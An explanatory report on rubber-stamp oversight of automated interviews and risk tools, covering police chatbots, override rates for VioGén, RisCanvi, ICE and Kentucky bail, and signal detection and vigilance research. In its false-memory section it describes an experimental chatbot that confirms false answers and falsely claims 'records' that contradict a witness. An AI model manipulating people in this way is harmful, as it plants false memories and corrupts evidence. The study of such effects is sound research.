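# Will human supervisors of automated interrogation step in? The evidence on rubber-stamp oversight

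## Automated interviewers and the people who supervise them

An automated interviewer is software that asks a person questions and chooses or adapts the next one. It may also score the answers. Social scientists use it to collect more accounts than human interviewers could, employers use it to screen job applicants, and border agencies have tried it on travellers. An automated interrogation is an automated interview conducted by or for an authority with a person the authority suspects, screens or detains.

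Proposals for automated interrogation usually include a human supervisor who watches or reviews the interview and can intervene by correcting, pausing, stopping or discarding it. This safeguard is useful only if supervisors intervene when an interview goes wrong. A supervisor who approves the machine's output without an examination that could have led to a different result is rubber-stamping, which looks from the outside much like careful supervision that found no problems. Hardly anyone has studied supervisors of automated interrogations directly, so the evidence comes mostly from unsupervised automated interviews, human interviews with an observer present, and officials who review other kinds of automated decisions.

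### How an automated interview runs

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research platform of the same name. The respondent reads a question on a screen and types an answer. A language model then checks the transcript against yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has refused to answer, whether there have been enough follow-ups, and whether an earlier answer already covers the next main question. Depending on the result, the system moves on, rewords the next question to fit what the person has said, or passes the transcript to a second model that writes a follow-up on the spot. The researchers write the main questions in advance and can require their exact wording. They receive the transcript at the end.

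A police or border version would probably add speech recognition at the start and a summary, draft statement or score at the end, before an official decides what happens to the person. Each addition can introduce errors and puts the official one step further from what the person said.

How much a supervisor has to watch depends on how much of the interview is scripted. A scripted kiosk works through a fixed list of questions, perhaps with branches, so someone can read every possible question before the first interview. Some systems also produce a credibility score, which estimates from voice, face, eyes or words whether an answer is deceptive. The AVATAR border kiosk is the best-known example. The questions in these systems may be entirely predictable, but the score is difficult to check. Conversational language models generate their own questions and replies, so no two interviews are the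 same. Some systems combine these types. AInterviewer, for example, follows a script for its main questions and generates the rest.

### Police use in late 2026

So far, police chatbots mostly handle enquiries. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched one called Bobbi in November 2025. It handled about 200 non-emergency conversations a day in its first six months, according to Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports crime* (2026). When the trial began, the public could not use it to report a crime, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant*. A British government white paper of January 2026 included chatbots for non-urgent queries in a £115 million technology programme, The National reported.

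The closest thing to a police interview by machine is a very short exchange with callers to Britain's 101 non-emergency line. In August 2026 the British government announced software that identifies why a person is calling and diverts calls meant for councils or other bodies. The government's news story, *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026), describes pilots in 15 forces. The software tells callers the reason it has identified, and they must accept or reject it. If the reason falls into a broad category, the software asks extra safeguarding questions, and if there is any doubt, the call goes straight to the police.

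Interviewing witnesses by chatbot remains a proposal. In the University of Portsmouth's *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* (2026), Becky Milne and Brandon May describe chatbots that could in theory take first accounts at scale and tools that would prompt a human interviewer in real time, and they want more research on both. A small but growing number of Michigan police departments already use AI to help write reports, according to ABC 10 News in *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts recommended AI for drafting police witness statements, as Legal Cheek reported in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*.

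No published account has surfaced of a police force that routinely lets AI interrogate suspects. This doesn't prove that none does, since security agencies seldom disclose how they question people, but expert lists also suggest that the practice is absent. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) sets out 15 policing tasks that language models could plausibly take on in England and Wales within five years. The list includes generating questions for a witness or victim, but not questioning a suspect.

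### What a supervisor has to catch

A fault is anything in an interview or its record that a supervisor should correct or stop under the rules. Many faults are in the questions. A leading question suggests its own answer. A question can also give a witness false information, such as by asking about the colour of a getaway car when there was no car. Pressure can range from a threat to repeating a question until the answer changes. Human interviewers commit these faults too. Milne and May cite John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely worked from assumptions and looked for confirmation. A fair comparison for an automated interviewer is therefore a human interviewer who also makes such mistakes.

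Automated interviewers can also miss things. A witness may be distressed or have misunderstood the question without showing it in typed words. When witnesses speak, transcription and summarising tools may garble dialect words for people or illegal goods, as Calder and colleagues warn, and may misrepresent children, people with learning difficulties and people speaking English as a second language. A safety filter may delete a swear word, which matters when the offence depends on exactly what someone said.

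Software can also introduce errors into the record itself. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried software that turned the audio of video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that these statements were harder to read than officers' own and contained invented material. One draft gave a woman average height and brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, reports a worse case, in which software drafting from body-camera audio put an officer at a scene where he or she had never been. A wrong credibility score is a similar error, but the recording may contain nothing that plainly contradicts it.

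Calder and colleagues add that spotting invented and missing details depends partly on the memories of the interviewer and the witness. If software asked the questions, no interviewer remembers the conversation. Unless somebody listened in, only the witness can say from memory that the statement is wrong.

### False memories

Correcting the record does not fix a contaminated memory. People rebuild a memory when they recall it, and wrong information that reaches them after an event can become part of what they remember. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

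Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how a chatbot affects witness memory, using GPT-4, a model long since superseded. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute recording of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test, while another first filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and the fourth got them from a generative chatbot that also commented on the answers. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. When a participant said yes, the generative chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the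 witness's attention to detail.

The researchers then counted how many of the five false details people accepted as real, straight away and a week later.

| What happened after the film | False details accepted at once | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot, same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

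The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so the chat format alone explains little. The feedback seems to have caused the additional harm. But the chatbot that gave feedback had been instructed to reinforce false answers, so the result may not carry over to a real interviewer. Its 36.4% measures the effect a validating interviewer can have on a witness and is a poor estimate of the effect of a carefully restrained one.

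Language models, though, are known to validate what people tell them even without being instructed to. In research still under way in 2026, Milne and May report that AI systems that validate and elaborate on a person's account can significantly reduce the accuracy of recall and increase errors. They give no figures yet, and they call the effect on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities an urgent unknown. In a separate experiment, which PsyPost described in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, misleading chatbots also made people less confident in their correct memories, an effect Chan and colleagues had not found.

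A chatbot that keeps to neutral questions can help witnesses remember more. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), Dando and Adam gave each of 90 mock witnesses either a brief chatbot interview, a brief in-person interview or no interview ten minutes after the event. The chatbot followed the College of Policing's protocol for first accounts. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth. Witnesses who had talked to the chatbot recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 52 after the in-person interview and 38 with no early interview. About 89% of what the chatbot group recalled was accurate, compared with 85% for those with no early interview. The difference between the chatbot and in-person interviews was not significant. The experiment supports holding an early neutral interview, by chatbot or in person, rather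 than waiting a week.

All of these were automated interviews with volunteers, and none had a supervisor who could break in. Supervisors can still learn something from them about what to look for. If the software tells a witness "your answer is correct", a supervisor can see from the transcript alone that this breaks good practice, whether or not there was a car. The misleading question is much harder to catch. A detective at the start of an inquiry may not know, as the experimenters did, that the robbers had walked, so the question about the camera would look reasonable.

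### Before, during or after

An agency can have a person check automated interviews at three points. One is approval beforehand, when someone tests the questions and the software and then lets the interviews run. AInterviewer supports this with a pilot mode, in which researchers run the interview against prepared answers or simulated respondents. This approval suits a scripted kiosk. With a language model, it covers the fixed questions but only a sample of the improvised ones, and Gårdhus and colleagues concede that their system can still steer a conversation in unintended directions.

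Live supervision means watching an interview while it runs, with the power to interrupt. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), regards real-time oversight as potentially the most important kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Live supervision is also demanding. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers in text chats with 41 students. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in interviews of similar length, so a live supervisor would have had that many more exchanges to follow. An agency that buys the software to save staff time will also be tempted to give each supervisor several interviews at once.

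Bobbi passes a chat to a human operator if it cannot answer or if the user asks for a person, as LBC explained in *Meet Bobbi*. This hand-over is useful but easily mistaken for live supervision. The software or the user has to start it, and nobody need be watching before then. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that automated systems will give up control when a case is unusual. The systems may not detect that a case is unusual.

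After-the-fact review means examining the recording, transcript, summary or score once the interview is over. On the first day of an experiment by Guven and colleagues, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers had to discard all four AI-led interviews from that day, and they revised the system. People do sometimes intervene on automated interviews, then, but this was an easy case because the fault was obvious, the researchers didn't have to answer to anyone for the delay, and they lost only four interviews with students. A detective who discards a robbery witness's account may have no other witness, and discarding it doesn't undo any changes the interview made to the witness's memory.

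### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers on human-machine work use two terms for how people fail when checking a machine. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a border officer might detain a traveller because of a middling credibility score, despite finding her story consistent and her papers in order. Automation complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it usually works. A reviewer who read the first fifty transcripts line by line but skims the next two hundred has become complacent, even if the reviewer may well have judged most of them correctly.

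An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software marks doubtful passages in yellow, and the supervisor reads only those and misses a leading question in plain black text. A commission error is following a machine's wrong output despite contradictory evidence, as when a supervisor hears a witness say on the recording that she saw no weapon but still signs a summary stating that she saw a knife. Complacency tends to produce omission errors and bias tends to produce commission errors, though the two overlap and researchers disagree about how sharply to separate them. More time with the recording may help a supervisor who isn't looking, but it does much less for one who has heard the contradiction and sided with the software.

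### From fault to correction in five steps

For a supervisor to correct a fault, five things have to happen in order.

1. **Shown.** The fault appears in what the supervisor sees or hears.
2. **Noticed.** The supervisor's attention lands on it.
3. **Judged a fault.** The supervisor concludes that it breaks the rules.
4. **Acted on.** The supervisor corrects, pauses, stops or discards something.
5. **In time.** The act comes early enough to prevent the harm.

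The chance of a correction is the product of the chances at each step, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(corrected) = P(shown) × P(noticed | shown) × P(judged a fault | noticed) × P(acted on | judged a fault) × P(in time | acted on)

One exchange from the experiment by Chan and colleagues shows how a supervisor could fail to correct a fault at any of these points. The generative chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo. The participant hesitantly said that no robber had one, which was correct. The chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. A supervisor who got only a summary saying that the witness described a tattooed robber would not learn of the fault. If she had the full transcript, she could miss the line among dozens of others. If she noticed it, she might believe that the software really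 had records. If she didn't believe that, she would still have to decide whether to discard a statement that her colleagues want. Even if she discarded it, the witness would still remember a tattoo.

No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor, and one weak step limits the share of faults that supervisors correct. In an invented example where each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, that share is about 59%. If noticing falls to two in ten, it drops to 13%. Making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 20%, whereas raising noticing alone to five in ten would bring it to 33%. An agency could give supervisors full authority, clear rules and a large stop button, and gain very little if the summaries they read leave out the faults.

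The deadline in the last step depends on the harm. A reviewer can fix an invented hair colour in a draft statement a week later, provided nobody has relied on the draft. But to stop the software from putting a false detail into a witness's memory, a supervisor has to act before it asks the question, or perhaps in the seconds before it confirms the answer. Even a diligent review afterwards does almost nothing about that harm, although it can still keep the statement out of court.

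The formula is exact as long as each chance refers to the faults that survived the previous step. Studies rarely measure it that way. One experiment tests whether people notice errors, another whether they defer to a machine once they have noticed, and the participants, tasks and faults all differ. Multiplying such figures gives a rough estimate at best, and it could well be too low, because the faults people notice tend to be blatant ones, which are also easier to judge. The separate studies are more reliable for identifying which step is likely to be the weak one.

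## How often officials overrule machines, and what an override rate shows

The override rate is the share of all machine outputs that supervisors change or reject. An agency can easily count these changes, but it seldom knows how many faults its supervisors correct. A rate near zero does not reliably indicate rubber-stamping, nor does a high one reliably indicate independent judgement. The published rates come from software that scores people for risk, not from automated interrogation. Human staff ask the questions and enter the answers, and the software returns a score or a recommendation. The rates are therefore evidence about officials who review a result, not about live supervision.

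### Two Spanish systems with few changes

Police in most of Spain use VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer takes her account and fills in a form, and the software turns the entries into one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". According to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), the level automatically determines the police protection she gets, from advice and emergency numbers to a permanent guard. The officer can raise the level but can't lower it.

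Officers left VioGén's risk score unchanged 95% of the time, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas took the figure from a 2014 study. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, still relies on it, and no newer count has surfaced. In 2019 the interior ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, which automatically moves some women from the lowest levels to "medium" or "high". The software now makes some of the corrections that officers used to make by hand, so the override rate could have fallen without officers becoming less careful. In January 2025 the government announced a further overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

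An officer who raises a level has to write an extra report to justify it, while accepting the score takes no explanation. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload grows. Martínez Cristóbal offers fear of blame as another reason. He argues that an official who departs from the score and turns out to be wrong is solely responsible, whereas one who followed it can point to the protocol. He bases this on documents and earlier research rather than interviews with officers, and it fits VioGén poorly. Because officers can only raise the level, a mistaken override wastes some patrol hours. An officer's career can end over a level left too low, as it was in the case described in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Fear of blame should therefore make officers raise levels often. If they rarely do, paperwork and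 workload are better explanations, unless the officers thought the scores were right.

Override statistics may also miss some disagreement. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form requires the officer's judgement, for instance on whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who is worried about a woman could answer the doubtful items with that worry in mind, and the software would then return the level the officer thought right, with no override recorded.

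Since 2009, Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, reoffend violently, be violent in prison, harm himself or break the conditions of leave. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, using either a 10-item screening or the full 43-item version. About 750 people work with the tool, and about 100 of them are "validators" who decide whether the risk level fits the information entered, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan administration, told AlgorithmWatch that the result matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". According to Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, a report for El País, Camps said that professionals change only 1% of results. Camps gave no period or count for either figure, and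 the override rates they imply could differ fivefold.

An unchanged RisCanvi score is also weaker evidence of deference than an unchanged VioGén score. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that staff can leave a score of "high" unchanged and still let the prisoner out, perhaps on shorter leave or with an electronic tag. Staff who do this have decided against what the score suggested without overriding it. The override rate also covers only prisoners who have a score, so an agency that counts overrides will miss cases with no valid assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time.

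### An agency can lower the rate by changing the tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to recommend whether to detain people during their immigration proceedings. Officers can depart from the recommendation, and supervisors can overrule the officers. In the tool's first year, officers overrode nearly 22% of its decisions, and in nearly 20% of cases it made no recommendation to detain or release. ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, and the override rate fell to 7.6%, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, which drew on a 2015 government review.

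The recommendations had changed, and nothing in those figures suggests that officers had become lazier. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, covers 19 successive versions of the algorithm and describes how the tool and its users repeatedly adapted to each other. An agency that keeps adjusting its software to match what staff already do will see fewer overrides, whether the staff's habits are good or bad.

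In 2017 ICE went further and removed its risk assessment tool's option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by taking advantage of how sudden the change was. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten and referred two-thirds fewer cases to a supervisor. Hausman found that officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. When they did order a release against the recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them, so a review meant to catch errors made it harder for officers to act on their disagreement with the tool.

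This is stronger evidence than a bare override rate because officials' decisions shifted when only the tool and its rules had changed. If officers and supervisors had been deciding each case on its own facts, removing the word "release" should have made little difference. We can't determine from this evidence which of the lost releases would have been sound.

The most recent count, reported in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3.5%. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security sampled 266 of those releases and found that 190 lacked a sufficient written justification. Their report, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended a formal policy on how officers document their reasons, especially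 when they deviate from the tool. Written reasons make an override easier to check, but if officers have to write more to disagree with the tool than to agree, such a policy also gives them a reason to agree.

### Polish clerks and Kentucky judges

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling system that was closer to an automated interview than the other tools here. A clerk asked an unemployed person the computer's questions and entered the replies. The questions sounded open but had predetermined answers. "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market", for example, had 22, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles that determined what help was available, according to GISWatch. HIIG reports that 2% of the unemployed were placed in the first profile, 65% in the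 second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

The evidence from Poland covers what officials thought of the profiling system, not how often they overruled it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. They still had to profile every unemployed person. Officials can evidently keep using a tool they think little of, so their acceptance of its results is poor evidence that they agree with them. A clerk who disagreed with a profile also couldn't have changed the list of 22 answers behind it, which might not have included the person's real obstacle.

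Kentucky's judges overruled their tool far more often. A 2011 law made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk became immediate release without money bail, but judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge granted such release to only 37% of these defendants, overruling the default about two times in three. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others almost never did. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for this group would have risen from 63% to 100%. It rose to 67%, then fell below 63% within a couple of years.

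Kentucky elects its judges. Stevenson and Doleac point to the common belief that voters punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge locks up someone harmless. Overruling the machine's recommendation was therefore politically safer here than following it. Fear of blame pushes officials towards whichever mistake nobody will hold against them, which can mean either following the software or overruling it. A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) proposed to go beyond a default and forbid detention on money bail unless the defendant met set requirements, which would leave judges less to overrule.

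The rates look comparable when set side by side, but they count different things.

| System and period | What counts as an override | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, study from 2014 | An officer changes the risk level | 5% | Eticas |
| RisCanvi, no period given | Prison staff change the risk level | 1%, or up to 5% | Pascual; AlgorithmWatch |
| ICE, first year | An officer departs from the tool's decision | nearly 22% | Vice |
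| ICE, after the 2014 changes | The same | 7.6% | Vice |
| ICE, fiscal years 2022–2023 | ICE releases a person the tool said to detain | 3.5% | HSToday |
| Kentucky, after the 2011 law | The median judge refuses release without money bail | 63% | Stevenson and Doleac |

The Spanish rows count changes to a score, while the American rows count decisions about a person. The last ICE row excludes cases where the tool did not recommend detention, and the Kentucky row excludes high-risk defendants. Ranking the six figures by how independent the officials were would therefore make little sense.

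### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Even a carefully counted override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer stopped the right interviews. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 automated interviews are faulty and that two reviewers are each assigned all of them. Reviewer A stops 40 of the faulty interviews and 10 sound ones, an override rate of 5%. Reviewer B stops 5% at random without looking at any of them, which on average means 2.5 faulty interviews and 47.5 sound ones.

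| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty interviews stopped, of 50 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Sound interviews stopped, of 950 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 5% |
| Faulty interviews approved | 10 | 47.5 |

Two further rates tell the reviewers apart. The detection rate is the share of actual faults on which a supervisor intervenes, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs on which a supervisor intervenes:

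detection rate = faulty outputs stopped ÷ all faulty outputs

false alarm rate = sound outputs stopped ÷ all sound outputs

B's interventions do not lower the share of faulty interviews. One interview in 20 was faulty before B's review, and one in 20 of the interviews B approves is faulty too. An agency that saw only A's and B's override rates would have no reason to prefer A.

The override rate mixes the other two. If f is the share of outputs that are faulty, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

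override rate = f × D + (1 − f) × F

For A this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105, or 5%. The agency knows only the override rate, not the three quantities on the right-hand side of the equation. Many combinations of machine accuracy and reviewer care produce the same rate.

### Telling faults apart and deciding when to stop

A reviewer's results depend on both how well she can tell faulty interviews from sound ones and how much suspicion she needs before she acts. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates these two factors.

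Imagine that every interview leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Sound interviews mostly leave little and faulty ones mostly leave more, but the two groups overlap, since a sound interview can look odd and a faulty one can look normal. If we plot suspicion along a line, each group forms a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer intervenes. It is measured from halfway between the peaks, so a positive c means that she demands rather a lot of suspicion before she stops anything. On the usual assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide, the two measures follow from the detection and false alarm rates:

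d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −[z(D) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 3.15, which is very high, and a c of about 0.73. Reviewer B's d′ is exactly 0, because B stops faulty and sound interviews equally often. (In medicine and in studies of risk tools, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate itself, and "specificity" means 100% minus the false alarm rate.)

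Two evaluations of RisCanvi show how moving a threshold changes a tool's detection and false alarm rates. An official evaluation from 2014, cited by AlgorithmWatch, counted both "medium" and "high" scores as predictions that a prisoner would reoffend, and found a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 43%. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, counted only "high" scores. For violent reoffending, it found that the full version had a detection rate of 28% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Most of the difference between the two results is in the threshold (c), which rises from −0.3 to 0.9, while the tool's ability to distinguish reoffenders from other prisoners (d′) falls only from about 0.9 to 0.7. The comparison is rough because the evaluations used different prisoners and different versions of the tool.

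Supervisors' thresholds shift in the same way. Suppose the agency reprimands Reviewer A for stopping sound interviews, and she raises her threshold by one standard deviation. She is as perceptive as before, but her detection rate falls from 80% to 44%. She now stops about 22 interviews, nearly all of them faulty, and lets 28 faulty ones through. If she instead lowers her threshold by one standard deviation from its original level, she catches 48 of the 50 faulty interviews but also stops about 91 sound ones. Her override rate is about 2% with the higher threshold and 14% with the lower one.

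Which threshold is right depends on what the two mistakes cost. A reviewer who wants to keep the total harm down should intervene whenever

chance of a fault > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed fault)

If missing a fault is nine times as bad as stopping an interview needlessly, a supervisor should stop any interview that has more than a 10% chance of being faulty. Most of her stops could then be mistaken even if she was doing her job properly. But a wrong decision may affect her quite differently from the person interviewed. Spain's extra report, ICE's second sign-off and Kentucky's elections all change the consequences an official faces for one decision or the other. That moves the threshold for stepping in without helping anyone tell a good output from a bad one. Training or a better view of the recording might help with that, but an agency that watched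 only the override rate couldn't tell whether it had changed officials' threshold or their ability to spot bad outputs.

### When a low rate is the right rate

If the software is rarely wrong, a good reviewer will rarely intervene. Suppose only 2 of 1,000 interviews are faulty. A perfect reviewer would override just those 2, or 0.2%. A reviewer who overrides 5% has stopped at least 48 sound interviews, and in a police inquiry each of those might mean that a witness has to go through the questions again.

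An early VioGén study, which Martínez Garay reports, followed 407 cases for three months. The software had rated 211 women as facing no appreciable risk, and three of them reported new violence. An officer with perfect foresight would have needed to move only those three out of the "no risk" group, less than 1% of the whole sample. Against that standard, an override rate of 5% isn't obviously too low, but the rate doesn't show whether officers raised the right cases, which is what matters. The study also doesn't establish how many women needed more protection, because it counted only reported violence and police protection may have prevented some attacks. The software rated the other 196 women at some level of risk, and 179 of them reported no new violence. Officers couldn't have corrected those false alarms even if they had recognised them all, because they aren't allowed to lower a risk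 level.

A low rate can sometimes prove something, though, if the agency knows from another source how often the machine is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more faults than the number of outputs they change, so

detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are faulty

RisCanvi's low override rate means staff can correct only a small share of its errors. Dribia Data Research's rough figure is that about 5% of prisoners do what the tool is meant to predict. At that rate, 1,000 full assessments for violent reoffending would include about 50 prisoners who go on to reoffend violently. The tool would rate about 36 of them below high risk and about 94 of the other 950 as high risk, making about 130 wrong predictions. If staff change 1% of results, they change 10, which would correct fewer than 8% of the errors even if every change was right.

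That doesn't make the validators negligent. Often nobody could have improved on a wrong prediction at the time, because a prisoner who seemed safe to everyone may still go on to attack someone. But however conscientiously the validators worked, they can't have been much of a safeguard against the tool's errors. With a rate of 5% the ceiling would be about 38%, which is one reason the discrepancy between Camps's two figures matters.

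A high override rate doesn't by itself reveal whether oversight is poor. Kentucky's judges departed from the default most of the time, but the figures don't show whether the defendants they refused to release without bail were more dangerous than those they released that way. The variation between judges is a bad sign. If some almost never grant such release and others grant it to more than 70% of defendants, they can hardly all be applying the same standard, unless their defendants differ enormously.

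### Data that would separate review from rubber-stamping

To calculate a detection rate, an agency has to re-examine the outputs its supervisors approved and count the faults they missed. Agencies tend to re-examine the outputs that supervisors stopped instead. The inspectors who sampled ICE's records drew all 266 from the releases that went against the tool. They could learn whether officers had justified their disagreement, but not how many of the other 327,724 people, whom ICE did not release against the tool's advice, had been wrongly recommended for detention. Similarly, an auditor who checked only the interviews that Reviewer A stopped would find that 40 of 50 stops were right, but would miss the 10 faults that A let through.

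Checking a random sample of approvals fills that gap. If examiners redid 100 of the interviews that A had approved, they would find about one fault on average, compared with five for B. Samples of this size would expose B fairly quickly but wouldn't measure A precisely, since about a third of them would contain no faults and make A look perfect. Because faults that matter are often rare, an agency may also want to plant known ones in the supervisors' workload.

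The second examiners shouldn't know what the software or the first reviewer concluded, or they may defer too. They also need better material than the first reviewer had, such as the full recording if the supervisor saw only a summary. Interviews are easier to check than risk scores, because two examiners with a recording can often agree within minutes that a question was leading, while nobody can tell on the day whether a prisoner rated "low" will reoffend. A question with a false premise, like the one about the robbers' car, is harder to catch.

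The agency should keep these results for each supervisor separately. An average of 5% could come from 20 supervisors who each stop one interview in 20, or from one who stops every interview and 19 who stop none. The agency should also record the direction of each change and the reason for it. Otherwise a supervisor who only deletes answers that help the suspect would look as diligent as one who corrects errors on both sides. If supervisors write down their own view before they see the machine's, the records will show how often it changed their minds, and a later check can establish whether those changes were for the better.

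Logs of what supervisors opened, and for how long, are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. If a supervisor approves a 40-minute interview after 20 seconds, without opening the recording or the transcript, the approval is a rubber stamp even if the interview was flawless. But a log showing that the recording was open for the full 40 minutes doesn't establish that the supervisor was listening closely, since they may have been answering email. The EDPS wants agencies to presume that a system is in effect deciding by itself when officials rely heavily on its recommendations. An agency that has an override rate but none of these other records has little evidence to rebut that presumption.

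## Noticing a fault: attention, rare errors and workload

A supervisor can't correct a fault she hasn't noticed. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied why attentive people miss things, first with radar operators and later with pilots, baggage screeners, radiologists and, most recently, people who check the work of AI agents. Nobody in these experiments supervised an interview, by a machine or a human, so how well the results carry over depends on how closely each task resembles following a conversation or checking a transcript.

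### Attention fades during a watch

On wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay, British radar observers watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his laboratory version of the task, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book.

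Many other laboratories have found this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three of them. During the watch, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. Signals came about every two minutes, far more often than a supervisor should see faults.

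Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers might lose sensitivity, or they might raise their threshold for reporting a fault. By the late 1970s most of the evidence pointed to the threshold, but a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity also fell in many kinds of task. The review adds a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. They would then make fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from lower sensitivity combined with a higher threshold.

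There is better evidence on what helps. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An agency that responds to a missed fault by reminding supervisors to concentrate is therefore relying on a remedy that Mackworth found ineffective.

A leading question spoken aloud lasts a few seconds. Watchers miss brief signals more often than longer ones, and detection improves until a signal lasts about four seconds. A typed question stays on the screen, so the supervisor of a text interview can still notice it later, unless she is already reading the next exchange. Conversation is also more interesting to follow than a clock hand, so her attention might decline more slowly.

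### Complacency when the machine is predictable

Mackworth's watchers had no machine to rely on. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with a constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with a variable one. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so people seem to have relaxed because the routine was predictable, not only because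 it was reliable.

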